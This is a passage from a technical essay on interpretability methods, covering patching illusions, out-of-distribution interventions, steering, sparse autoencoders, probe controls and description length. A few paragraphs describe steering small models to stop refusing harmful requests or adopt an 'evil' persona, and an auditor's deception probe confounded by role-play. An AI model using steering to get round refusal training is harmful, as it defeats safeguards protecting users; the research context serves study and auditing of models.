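In the most telling control, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, ran DAS on the result, and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. Such a direction can therefore exist whatever the MLP has learned, because the MLP sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it.

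This also helps explain why editing a fact can work even in layers that do not seem to store it, as Peter Hase and colleagues found earlier. Such an edit makes a small change to the weights of one layer so that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, gives a new answer to a factual question. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 the edit is nearly equivalent to intervening on a single direction, and that removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates almost all of the effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

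The GPT-2 results could also mean that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other, so that patching the whole block has no effect. The sum and the difference of the first two units in the three-unit network behave this way. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think it is unlikely. Strong signals that cancel almost perfectly should be rare. They also argue that a direction of this kind should exist in every MLP between two parts that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

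### The reply from the makers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They formalise an illusory direction as one whose effect shrinks a lot when we remove the part of it that later layers ignore. They then apply this test to the third unit of the small network, which both sides regard as the right answer.

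The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of the third unit's direction that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). The remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching from 5 into 1 along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change, so the correct direction counts as an illusion under this test.

Under the same calculation, the mixture of the first two units keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the bad direction above the good one. The original code for the GPT-2 experiments rescales the remaining part to length 1 before patching. With this rescaling, both directions keep 100% of their effect, because the small network's single output responds to only one direction and the rescaled test turns every candidate into that direction. Neither version of the test identifies the good direction in this network.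 The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test is less trivial there.

Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that there is no reason to expect activations on real inputs to vary only along dimensions that later layers use. A good description of how the activations vary will therefore often include dimensions that later layers ignore.

The strict form of the distribution rule has a similar problem. Patching the third unit produces (1, 0, 5), and no input produces that activation either, because every input makes the first and third numbers equal. The rule therefore rejects the good patch along with the bad one. We could instead require only that each number stay within its usual range. This looser rule accepts the patch to the third unit and rejects the mixture, since the second unit has to stay at 0.

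But that verdict depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that a rotation can give the mixture the third unit's role, so that it carries the input to the output while the other two new coordinates are disconnected and dormant. In these coordinates the mixture passes the range check and the third unit fails it, although the network computes exactly what it did before. They respond that the boundaries between components matter in real networks, because attention heads and MLPs do different jobs, and a rotation that made the MLP direction in GPT-2 look natural would have to mix the two.

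Wu and colleagues also regard the search in these experiments as a failure, because the direction it found flips only 4.2% of answers. They add that the logit difference can mislead. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half although the probabilities have barely changed. This matters less for the GPT-2 result, because the model normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would lower that ratio to roughly 6 or 7, which is a large effect for one of several components that contribute to the answer.

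Their objection to a second experiment, which changed facts in GPT-2 XL, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction matches only the uninteresting algorithm "return the source run's answer", and it is likely to overfit.

The two groups agree that the MLP in layer 8 carries hardly any information about the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search there, they got an IIA of 4%, against 70% in the residual stream. Their reply refutes the removal test as a general definition of a false variable, but it doesn't explain away the random-weights control or the finding that copying the whole MLP activation has no effect in the predicted direction. A patch can still work through a path that the model never uses on the data.

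### Most partial patches leave the distribution

The problem with applying the strict rule to the third unit is typical. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Two of these states are (r, 0) and (0, r). If we copy the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r), we get (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

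They then prove that this happens for nearly every shape. If no coordinate patch can leave the set of natural states, the set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates can take. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural state that has the first value, copying in the second value from a state that has it, and so on, without ever leaving the set. If the set is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. With a ball or a tilted ellipse, some patch will land outside.

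The same argument applies to the coordinates that DAS learns. Patches are guaranteed to stay within the activation distribution only if every combination of the variables' values occurs naturally. The distribution rule therefore conflicts with Woodward's criterion that one should be able to set each variable regardless of the others' values. If two variables always move together in the data, only an unnatural combination can show which of them the output depends on, and a rule that forbids all such combinations prevents us from finding out.

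Grant and colleagues also measured how far three popular methods move the activations of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of activations.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and the researchers used this reconstruction in place of the original.
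- Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that activations must be moved to turn one set into the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of natural activations. All three methods produced distances above this baseline. The researchers add that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because whether a departure matters depends on how the network processes it.

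### Harmless and harmful departures

Some departures from the activation distribution are harmless because they don't affect later layers. If a layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. In the four-row network for "A and B", the output depends only on the sum. Changing the difference from 0 to 1 when both inputs are true therefore leaves the output the same, even though no input produces a sum of 2 and a difference of 1. Grant and colleagues describe another case, in which later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative. A patch can then combine two sizes that never occur together without changing the output of those layers.

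Whether a departure from the activation distribution is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels out by the end of the network may still alter a middle layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

Harmful departures switch on a hidden path, a part of the network that is silent for natural states but affects the output after the patch. Grant and colleagues give an example that we can work through by hand. The activation has four numbers, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

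- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 = b − 0.5
- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

Each unit replaces a negative result with 0, and the score is the sum of the three outputs. A positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states.

The average class-A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Mean-difference patching therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to each class-B state.

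| State | (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
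| Midpoint of the A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches fully succeed in turning class B into class A, but in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. The patch in case 2 works through unit 1, which is also active in natural class-A states.

As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest moving each patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of class-A states. Here the hull is the line segment between the two natural states. Both patched states move to its midpoint, where the score is 0. The researchers take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the distribution.

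That inference is not justified, because the midpoint isn't a natural state either. It lies inside the convex hull but outside the distribution. Every other point on the segment has a positive score, so the correction moves both patched states to the only point in the hull that the network does not assign to class A. The correction even removes the effect in case 2, which involved no silent unit.

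Language models have the same problem when their natural states lie on a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model learned to predict numbers with the right average and spread, and its activations for averages between 300 and 700 formed a curve. The researchers then tried to shift the average of the model's predictions from 300 towards 500. When they moved the activation in a straight line towards the one for 700, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their average reached 500. Moving the activation along the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value.

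Hidden paths can also escape notice because they affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third class, C, and a context number that can push the output towards it. With natural states, the network chooses C only when this number exceeds 1.25, but after the patch in case 1, it chooses C whenever the number exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tests only contexts below 0.75 will see the patch produce class A every time. Reliably finding such paths would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patches depart from natural states and repeating the patches in varied contexts.

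### Training patches to stay close

Instead of rejecting patches afterwards, one can train the alignment map to avoid unnatural states. Grant and colleagues do this with a penalty. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which the first pair matches and the second differs. They collect natural activations from inputs where this is true and average them into a target, t. If p is the patched activation, the penalty is:

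½ |p − t|² − ½ cos(p, t)

The first term grows with the distance between the two activations, and the second lowers the penalty when they point in similar directions. The researchers multiply the penalty by a chosen weight and add it to the usual DAS loss.

Adding the penalty with a small weight to a published Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. In a simpler test with artificial activations, the researchers trained one map with only the DAS loss and another with only a version of the penalty that applies to the variables' own coordinates. The average distance along those coordinates was 0.032 for the first map and 0.007 for the second, and IIA was above 99% for both.

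They also trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another. The maps trained with the penalty did better, and across 30 training runs, distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. This suggests that keeping interventions close to the activation distribution has a practical benefit, although the evidence comes from a small artificial task.

Grant and colleagues say that the penalty reduces departures but doesn't guarantee that hidden paths stay inactive, and that it penalizes harmless departures too. The penalty can also pull patches towards a state outside the intended class. In the two-layer example, its target would be the average of the natural class-A states, which is the midpoint with a score of 0, and the network doesn't treat that state as class A. Building a target requires natural inputs with the right combination of values, and the published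 experiment had so few that the researchers had to generate new ones.

### No prompt produces a steered state

A common way to control a language model is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. Researchers often treat a successful steering vector as evidence of how the model represents a concept such as refusal. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activations.

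The reason is similar to the counting step in the proof that any algorithm fits any network. All possible prompts can be put in a list, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space. A shift by a random vector has zero probability of landing exactly on another of those points. Mishra and colleagues extend this to the vectors people use in practice, which are differences between two average activations. Someone could choose a vector that exactly reproduces a particular prompt's state at one word, but the shifted run would almost surely differ from that prompt's run at the next word.

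They also steered three small models to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an "evil" persona, then searched for prompts that would produce the same activations. The search algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first word every time. When the researchers forced it to choose the nearest word at each position, it usually returned the original prompt. The steered states were unreachable by any prompt, but they were usually still closer to the original prompt's states than to those of any alternative the algorithm tried.

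One of the models also complied when its prompt contained enough examples of compliant answers, but adding more examples moved its activations further from those produced by steering. Similar behaviour can therefore come from different internal states, and a steering vector that stops refusals may not show how a prompt would stop them.

The theorem requires an exact match and ignores rounding. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt could come to matching. Requiring an exact match is far too strict a test for false variables, because it rejects almost every steering vector, whether or not its effect is misleading.

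### How natural states behave in later layers

It may be more useful to ask whether later layers process a state as they process natural ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied this in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around circles and measured how the next few layers stretched or compressed the space. Natural activations lay in basins, which are compressed regions where small disturbances shrink relative to the surroundings. Stretched zones separated the basins.

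They also made synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so each number had the right average and spread, and each pair had the right correlation. Natural activations usually got a little longer as they passed through the layers, while synthetic ones often got shorter. At the best layer, this difference in growth separated the two kinds with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The synthetic activations would have passed a check based on means and correlations, even though the network processed them differently.

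Steering could move an activation from one basin to another. In a Llama model, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into separate basins. Moving the activation at just the first word of an answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless question, and the activations at later words then fell into the same basin without further steering. To steer from English to Chinese, the researchers sized each push so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On text from a new source, the model then chose non-Chinese characters 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best push of fixed size.

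So a steered state can lie in a region that the model uses for the behaviour in question even if no prompt produces that state. Distance alone doesn't show whether it does, because a state may be closest to the original prompt's states but across a boundary from them.

Basins also complicate the distribution rule. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, they began to grow more like natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. If so, fluent output after a patch doesn't show that the patched state was natural, because later layers may have repaired it. The work is exploratory, and for many measurements the researchers removed the surrounding text to isolate the effect of the MLPs.

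### Which distribution, and how close?

"Within the distribution" can mean several things, and each has a known weakness.

| Requirement | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Some input produces exactly this state | It rejects the correct unit in the three-unit network and nearly all steering |
| Each number stays in its usual range | The verdict changes if we rotate the coordinates |
| The state lies in the convex hull of natural states | It accepts the class-A midpoint, which scores 0 |
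| The state fits the natural mean and covariance | It accepts synthetic states that later layers treat differently |
| The state is close to its natural neighbours | The result depends on the sample, and a short distance can cross a boundary |
| The patched states as a group are close to the natural ones | A good average can hide a few bad patches |
| Later layers treat the state as natural | Error correction can hide the departure |

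A measure of distance works best together with a check on the departure's effects. Grant and colleagues propose finding the natural activations nearest to the patched one, fitting a flat surface through them, and splitting the patched activation into a point on that surface and a leftover. They then add the leftover to many other natural activations and treat the departure as harmless if the outputs hardly change. This could miss some effects that appear only in rare contexts, but it separates large harmless departures from small ones that matter.

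Researchers also have to say which inputs define the distribution, because a direction is dormant only relative to some set of inputs. A direction that never varies across sentences about Mary and John may vary often in computer code. If the reference set includes all text, a patch along that direction may count as natural even though the resulting state never occurs in the task's sentences. For a claim about how GPT-2 chooses between two names, the task's sentences are the right reference set. An auditor who wants to monitor a deployed model needs the inputs it receives in use.

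Grant and colleagues use an even narrower reference. When a patch is supposed to produce class A, they compare the result only with natural class-A states. This is a better standard for testing a variable, since a patch meant to set "the first pair matches" to true should produce a state like those in which the first pair does match. But it relies on the researcher's own labels to group the states.

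### Would the rule block the proof that any algorithm fits any network?

The proof by Sutter and colleagues must assign mixed codes such as (7, 4, 4), which combine values from two runs, to some activations, and it uses activations that no ordinary run produces. The proof fails at this step if patches may create only states that some input produces, but that restriction also rules out most legitimate experiments.

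The construction seems to work again if the rule allows activations that differ even slightly from natural ones. The network answers ordinary inputs correctly, so for every answer that occurs, some natural activation leads to it. Activations close enough to that one lead to the same answer, and there are more than enough of them for every code on the list. The map can therefore place each mixed code right next to a natural activation that leads to the answer required for that code.

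Comparing patches only with natural states that have the same variable values doesn't rule out false variables either, as long as those values determine the answer and every combination of them occurs, because the network already gives the right answer for each combination. The resulting map would be extremely intricate, with unrelated codes for neighbouring activations. Restricting the map itself, for example to rotations, limits this intricacy, but a rule about activations does not.

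Keeping interventions within the distribution also fails to rule out a false variable in the matching-pairs circuit, which involves no infinite lists. This variable, B2, exists only as agreement between D1 (whether the first pair matches) and D2 (the final answer). All four combinations of D1 and D2 occur naturally, so no patch can leave the distribution, even under the strictest definition, and B2 passes every time.

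### A false label on a natural direction

The rule also doesn't prevent a researcher from mislabeling a variable. Suppose an auditor collects 100 prompts on which a model lied and 100 on which it was honest, and only the lies happened during role-play. A direction that tracks role-play will separate the two groups perfectly. Its value varies in ordinary use, so she can copy it from one prompt to another without producing unusual activations. If the model lies more readily in role-play, copying in the value from a role-play prompt may even make it lie.

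The direction may be a natural variable that the network computes and uses, but it is mislabeled as deception. Probes for truth can be mislabeled in the same way. Comparing patched activations with natural ones cannot reveal the error, because the activations are the same whatever the direction is called. To find it, the auditor needs prompts on which the model lies outside role-play, or role-plays without lying.

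## Do sparsity and short descriptions pick out the right variables?

The false map that survives the distribution rule is extremely intricate, and so is a lookup table. A preference for simple variables targets that intricacy, but "simplicity" can mean at least three things:

- Sparsity: only a few features (entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary) are active on any one input.
- A simple probe or alignment map: the tool that reads the variable is too weak to compute it by itself.
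- A short total description: it takes few bits to state the explanation plus whatever it leaves unexplained.

A variable can do well on sparsity and badly on description length, or the reverse. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that a network could store an entire body of text as a string of digits in a single weight. The network would be very sparse, but its description would not be short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, likewise warn that counting an explanation's entities may give a different ranking from counting its bits, because a very complex entity and a very simple one each count as one.

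### The two-part formula

The minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows it. An outcome to which the hypothesis gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A label predicted with 50% confidence therefore costs 1 bit, and one correctly predicted with 99% confidence costs about 0.01 bits.

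The lookup table for deception lists 200 activations and their labels. Sending the labels to someone who already has the activations takes 200 bits. The table saves nothing because it contains the same 200 labels, whereas a 20-bit rule that gets every label right would save 180 bits. Labels assigned by coin toss rarely have such a rule. There are fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 190 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the 2²⁰⁰ possible ways to label the activations has a description that short. A short rule is therefore good evidence of a pattern in the labels, although the pattern may be role-play rather than deception.

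If applied crudely, the formula also rejects valid probes. A direction in a space of 4,000 dimensions takes 32,000 bits to write down at 8 bits per number, which is 160 times as many bits as the labels it predicts. A researcher needs either many more labels or a shorter way to describe the direction.

### The price of a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each dictionary entry by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training typically minimises

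|x − x̂|² + λ × (a penalty on active features)

where λ sets how much sparsity matters. Some versions instead fix the number of active features directly.

Suppose 64 of 16,384 features are active. Naming one feature takes 14 bits, so naming 64 in order takes 896 bits. The order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(64!), or about 296 bits, and leaves about 600. In general, the number of bits needed to name k active features out of D is log₂ of the number of ways to choose k features from D. Recording each active feature's strength takes another 7 bits, which brings the total to about 1,048 bits per activation.

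| Dictionary size | Active features | Bits to name them | Bits for strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 64 | 600 | 448 | 1,048 |
| 1,048,576 | 56 | 871 | 392 | 1,263 |
| 1,048,576 | 45 | 714 | 315 | 1,029 |

The larger dictionary is sparser, with 56 active features, but its descriptions are longer because specifying each feature from among a million others takes more information. Its descriptions would be shorter only with 45 or fewer active features.

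Describing the dictionary takes bits too. If each activation has 2,000 numbers, the smaller dictionary takes about 262 million bits at 8 bits per number. That is 262 bits per activation when spread over a million activations, but only about a quarter of a bit over a billion. The larger dictionary takes 64 times as many bits.

The answer also depends on what counts as one entry. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses this formula to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose entries come in blocks that switch on together. If we group the 16,384 entries into 4,096 blocks of four and 16 blocks are active, naming the active blocks takes about 148 bits, compared with 600 for naming 64 separate entries. The 64 strengths take the same number of bits as before. Blocks of two to four entries gave the shortest descriptions in that work. A variable that needs two dimensions, such as the circle for days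 of the week, can be a single block in a block dictionary but two separate entries in an ordinary SAE.

### Choosing SAEs by description length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed selecting SAEs by description length rather than sparsity. It used a slightly cruder formula, an upper bound of k(B + log₂ D) bits, where B is the number of bits per strength. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000, the bound is 1,405 bits per token (a word or word fragment). Sending the raw activation's 768 numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

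Their third case was a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so exactly one feature is active at a time. They gave its description length as 13,993 bits, but they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The correct result is 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's description but shorter than the raw activation. The comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

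The problem with the giant dictionary is its size, which this calculation leaves out. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the bits needed to send the dictionary because it is sent only once, so its share per activation shrinks as the data grow. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, but not for one that grows with the data, as a lookup table does.

The main experiment compared SAEs of different widths, trained to the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments and dots. Very wide and sparse ones learned whole digits that resembled training examples. The SAE with the shortest description was in between and learned pen strokes, which many digits share. The evidence that strokes are the right variables is that people find them sensible. The experiment didn't test whether any network uses them.

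Ayonrinde and colleagues also showed why sparsity alone favors splitting features unnecessarily. Suppose an activation may contain A, B, both or neither. An SAE can learn one feature for A and one for B, or it can learn three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, because it uses one feature instead of two when A and B occur together. But its description can be longer. If A and B are independent and each occurs 10% of the time, the two-feature version takes 0.938 bits per activation and the three-feature version takes 0.954.

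The preference reverses when A and B usually occur together. If each still occurs in 10% of cases but both occur in 9%, the three features take 0.60 bits and the two features take 0.938. The shortest description now treats "both" as a basic unit, even though the network is the same and only how often A and B occur together in the data has changed. Later layers might use A and B for separate purposes, in which case the natural variables are still A and B.

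### When a false dictionary beats the true one

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested sparsity on artificial activations, which they made by adding up known features. There were 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. SAEs that could use 11 features per activation recovered the true ones, but SAEs limited to five features per activation learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together.

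The mixtures had lower squared error, the usual measure. With five active features, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. An SAE limited to too few active features can use one feature to represent others that usually occur with it. Features that rarely occur together also mix, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature that includes a negative Harry Potter component.

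The low limit causes this, not a failure of the search. In a smaller experiment, training started from the correct features, with a limit of 1.8 active features per activation where the true average was 2, and moved away from them. The paper also proves that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so a small step towards a mixture of features always reduces that error.

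A limit that is too high also causes mixing, although many features stay correct. There is therefore a right amount of sparsity, and the researchers suggest finding it by measuring how much the dictionary's entries overlap, since mixed entries have features in common. In the artificial data, the overlap was lowest when the limit matched the true number. In Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, the limit chosen this way matched the one at which probes using a few features worked best. The researchers conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse. If lying and role-play usually occur together in an auditor's data, such an SAE could blend them into one feature that looks cleaner than the two real ones.

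### How powerful may a probe be?

Language researchers argued about how simple probes should be before SAEs became popular. The worry was that a powerful probe could learn the task itself, as a non-linear alignment map can, instead of reading the answer from the network.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check on how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

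A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags but let the probe memorise many more of the random ones. Comparing selectivity could also change conclusions about the network. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.0.

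Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that if the purpose of probing is to measure how much information an activation carries about a property, then every probe underestimates that information, apart from sampling error, and the best probe comes closest. They therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and an activation encoding the answer.

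The same argument implies that a perfect probe would measure the same amount of information in any network that keeps its inputs distinct, trained or not. Different sentences almost surely produce different activations, so the activations determine the sentence and carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that probing may not be well founded until someone defines what it means for information to be easy to extract.

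Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered such a definition. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels and that Bob has only the activations. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ labels, the total is

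t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Nobody ever sends the probe's weights, so the 32,000-bit charge for a direction disappears. A complicated rule still costs more, because the probe needs more examples to learn it and predicts badly until then. Their results for ELMo, with code lengths in thousands of bits, were:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
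|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. A second method, which counts the probe's weights directly in the description length, gave similar results, and seeing the difference didn't require tuning the probe's size.

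*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that a preference for simple probes can pick the wrong network. On simple grammatical tasks, a code that only identifies each word is easier for a probe to read than the activations of BERT, a much more capable model, so the preference favours the code. The paper also observed that a description-length penalty on weights depends on a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely, and that one can "hack" this prior to favour a chosen probe. It recommended reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

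Control tasks also had problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Its selectivity was the worst in the comparison, but another test had shown the opposite. The likely problem is the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. If activations make the word easy to identify, they help even a weak probe succeed. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the distinction between a rich activation and a probe that learns the task. They also found that the rival controls of Hewitt and Liang and of Pimentel and colleagues have the same error apart from irrelevant terms.

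Neither side won the dispute because one was measuring the amount of information and the other how easily it can be extracted. Neither measurement shows that the network uses the information. But control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

The best current controls test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperform the control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC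 margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

The auditor whose examples of lying all came from role-play could do the same if she thought to check for role-play. She would shuffle her labels separately within the role-play prompts and within the other prompts. Every role-play example is a lie and every other example is honest, so the shuffle would change nothing. The control probe would match the real one, and the selectivity of zero would show that her examples can't separate lying from role-play.

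### Charging for the alignment map

Counting bits also works for the proof that any algorithm fits any network, a case where the distribution rule fails. A rotation of 16 coordinates takes only 960 bits at 8 bits per angle, but the map in the proof has to store its answers one by one. If a million patches have one-bit answers with no pattern, the map needs a million bits, which is no shorter than a list of the answers.

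A trained non-linear map is harder to rule out. The eight-layer map for untrained Pythia models, for example, did more than list answers. Describing such a map takes a fixed number of bits, and with enough trials the map saves more bits than that. A low total would then show only that someone has found the pattern in the task. To learn what the network contributes, the researcher has to compare this total with the number of bits needed to learn the same task from the raw input or from an untrained network.

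### Decomposing the parameters instead

Parameter decomposition looks for short descriptions of the weights that perform a computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations that result from it. The method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that should add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on each input and each as simple as possible. This recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one whose mechanisms were spread over several layers.

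Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads the activation along one direction and writes along one direction. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million numbers, while such a piece needs only 3,840.
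2. Train a helper network to rate, from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is at each position in the text.
3. Penalise high ratings, so that the model needs few pieces at a time. Add a further penalty on pieces that are needed often, which discourages merging unrelated jobs into one piece.
4. Remove the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in combinations that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. Train the pieces and ratings so that the model's output stays the same.

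Without the last step, sparsity would permit a lookup table. One could invent a component for each training input that produces the right output on that input, then add a single leftover component so that they all sum to the original weights. Each input would need only one component, and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. The removal test adds a causal requirement that rules out the table, because leaving in some of the supposedly unnecessary components disrupts the output.

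The method produced 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average the model needed 205 of them at each position, and specifying which ones takes roughly 1,400 bits. The model's prediction loss was 2.71 originally and 2.72 with all the pieces in place. It rose to 2.84 when the researchers removed unnecessary pieces at random, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute. When they kept only the pieces rated above 0.5, the loss was 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% of its compute.

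The decomposition was not robust to an adversarial search for harmful combinations of "unnecessary" pieces. The change in output, measured by KL divergence (0 when two sets of predictions are identical), was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up many tiny, meaningless effects until they change the output. They haven't settled how much robustness to require.

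They also acknowledge that the method minimises the description length of the weights in use, which is "merely a proxy measure" for their aim of a short description of the computation, including the non-linear functions the network applies to its weighted sums. They say the field has no principled general measure of how simple a computation is.

### Short in which language?

All of these methods have a deeper problem, which is that the length of a description depends on the language. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs the longer definition, so a preference for short descriptions will lead them to choose the gerrymandered variable.

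Directions have the same problem. In the three-unit network, the false direction was an equal mix of two units, so it took two numbers to state, while the true direction took only one. After the rotation that Makelov and colleagues describe, the false direction lies along a single coordinate, so it also takes only one number to state.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states and proves. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in a language U. For any two suitable general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

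|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To prove this, we can write an interpreter for V in the language U. Any program in V will run in U if the interpreter comes first, so the description of x in U is longer than the one in V by at most the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

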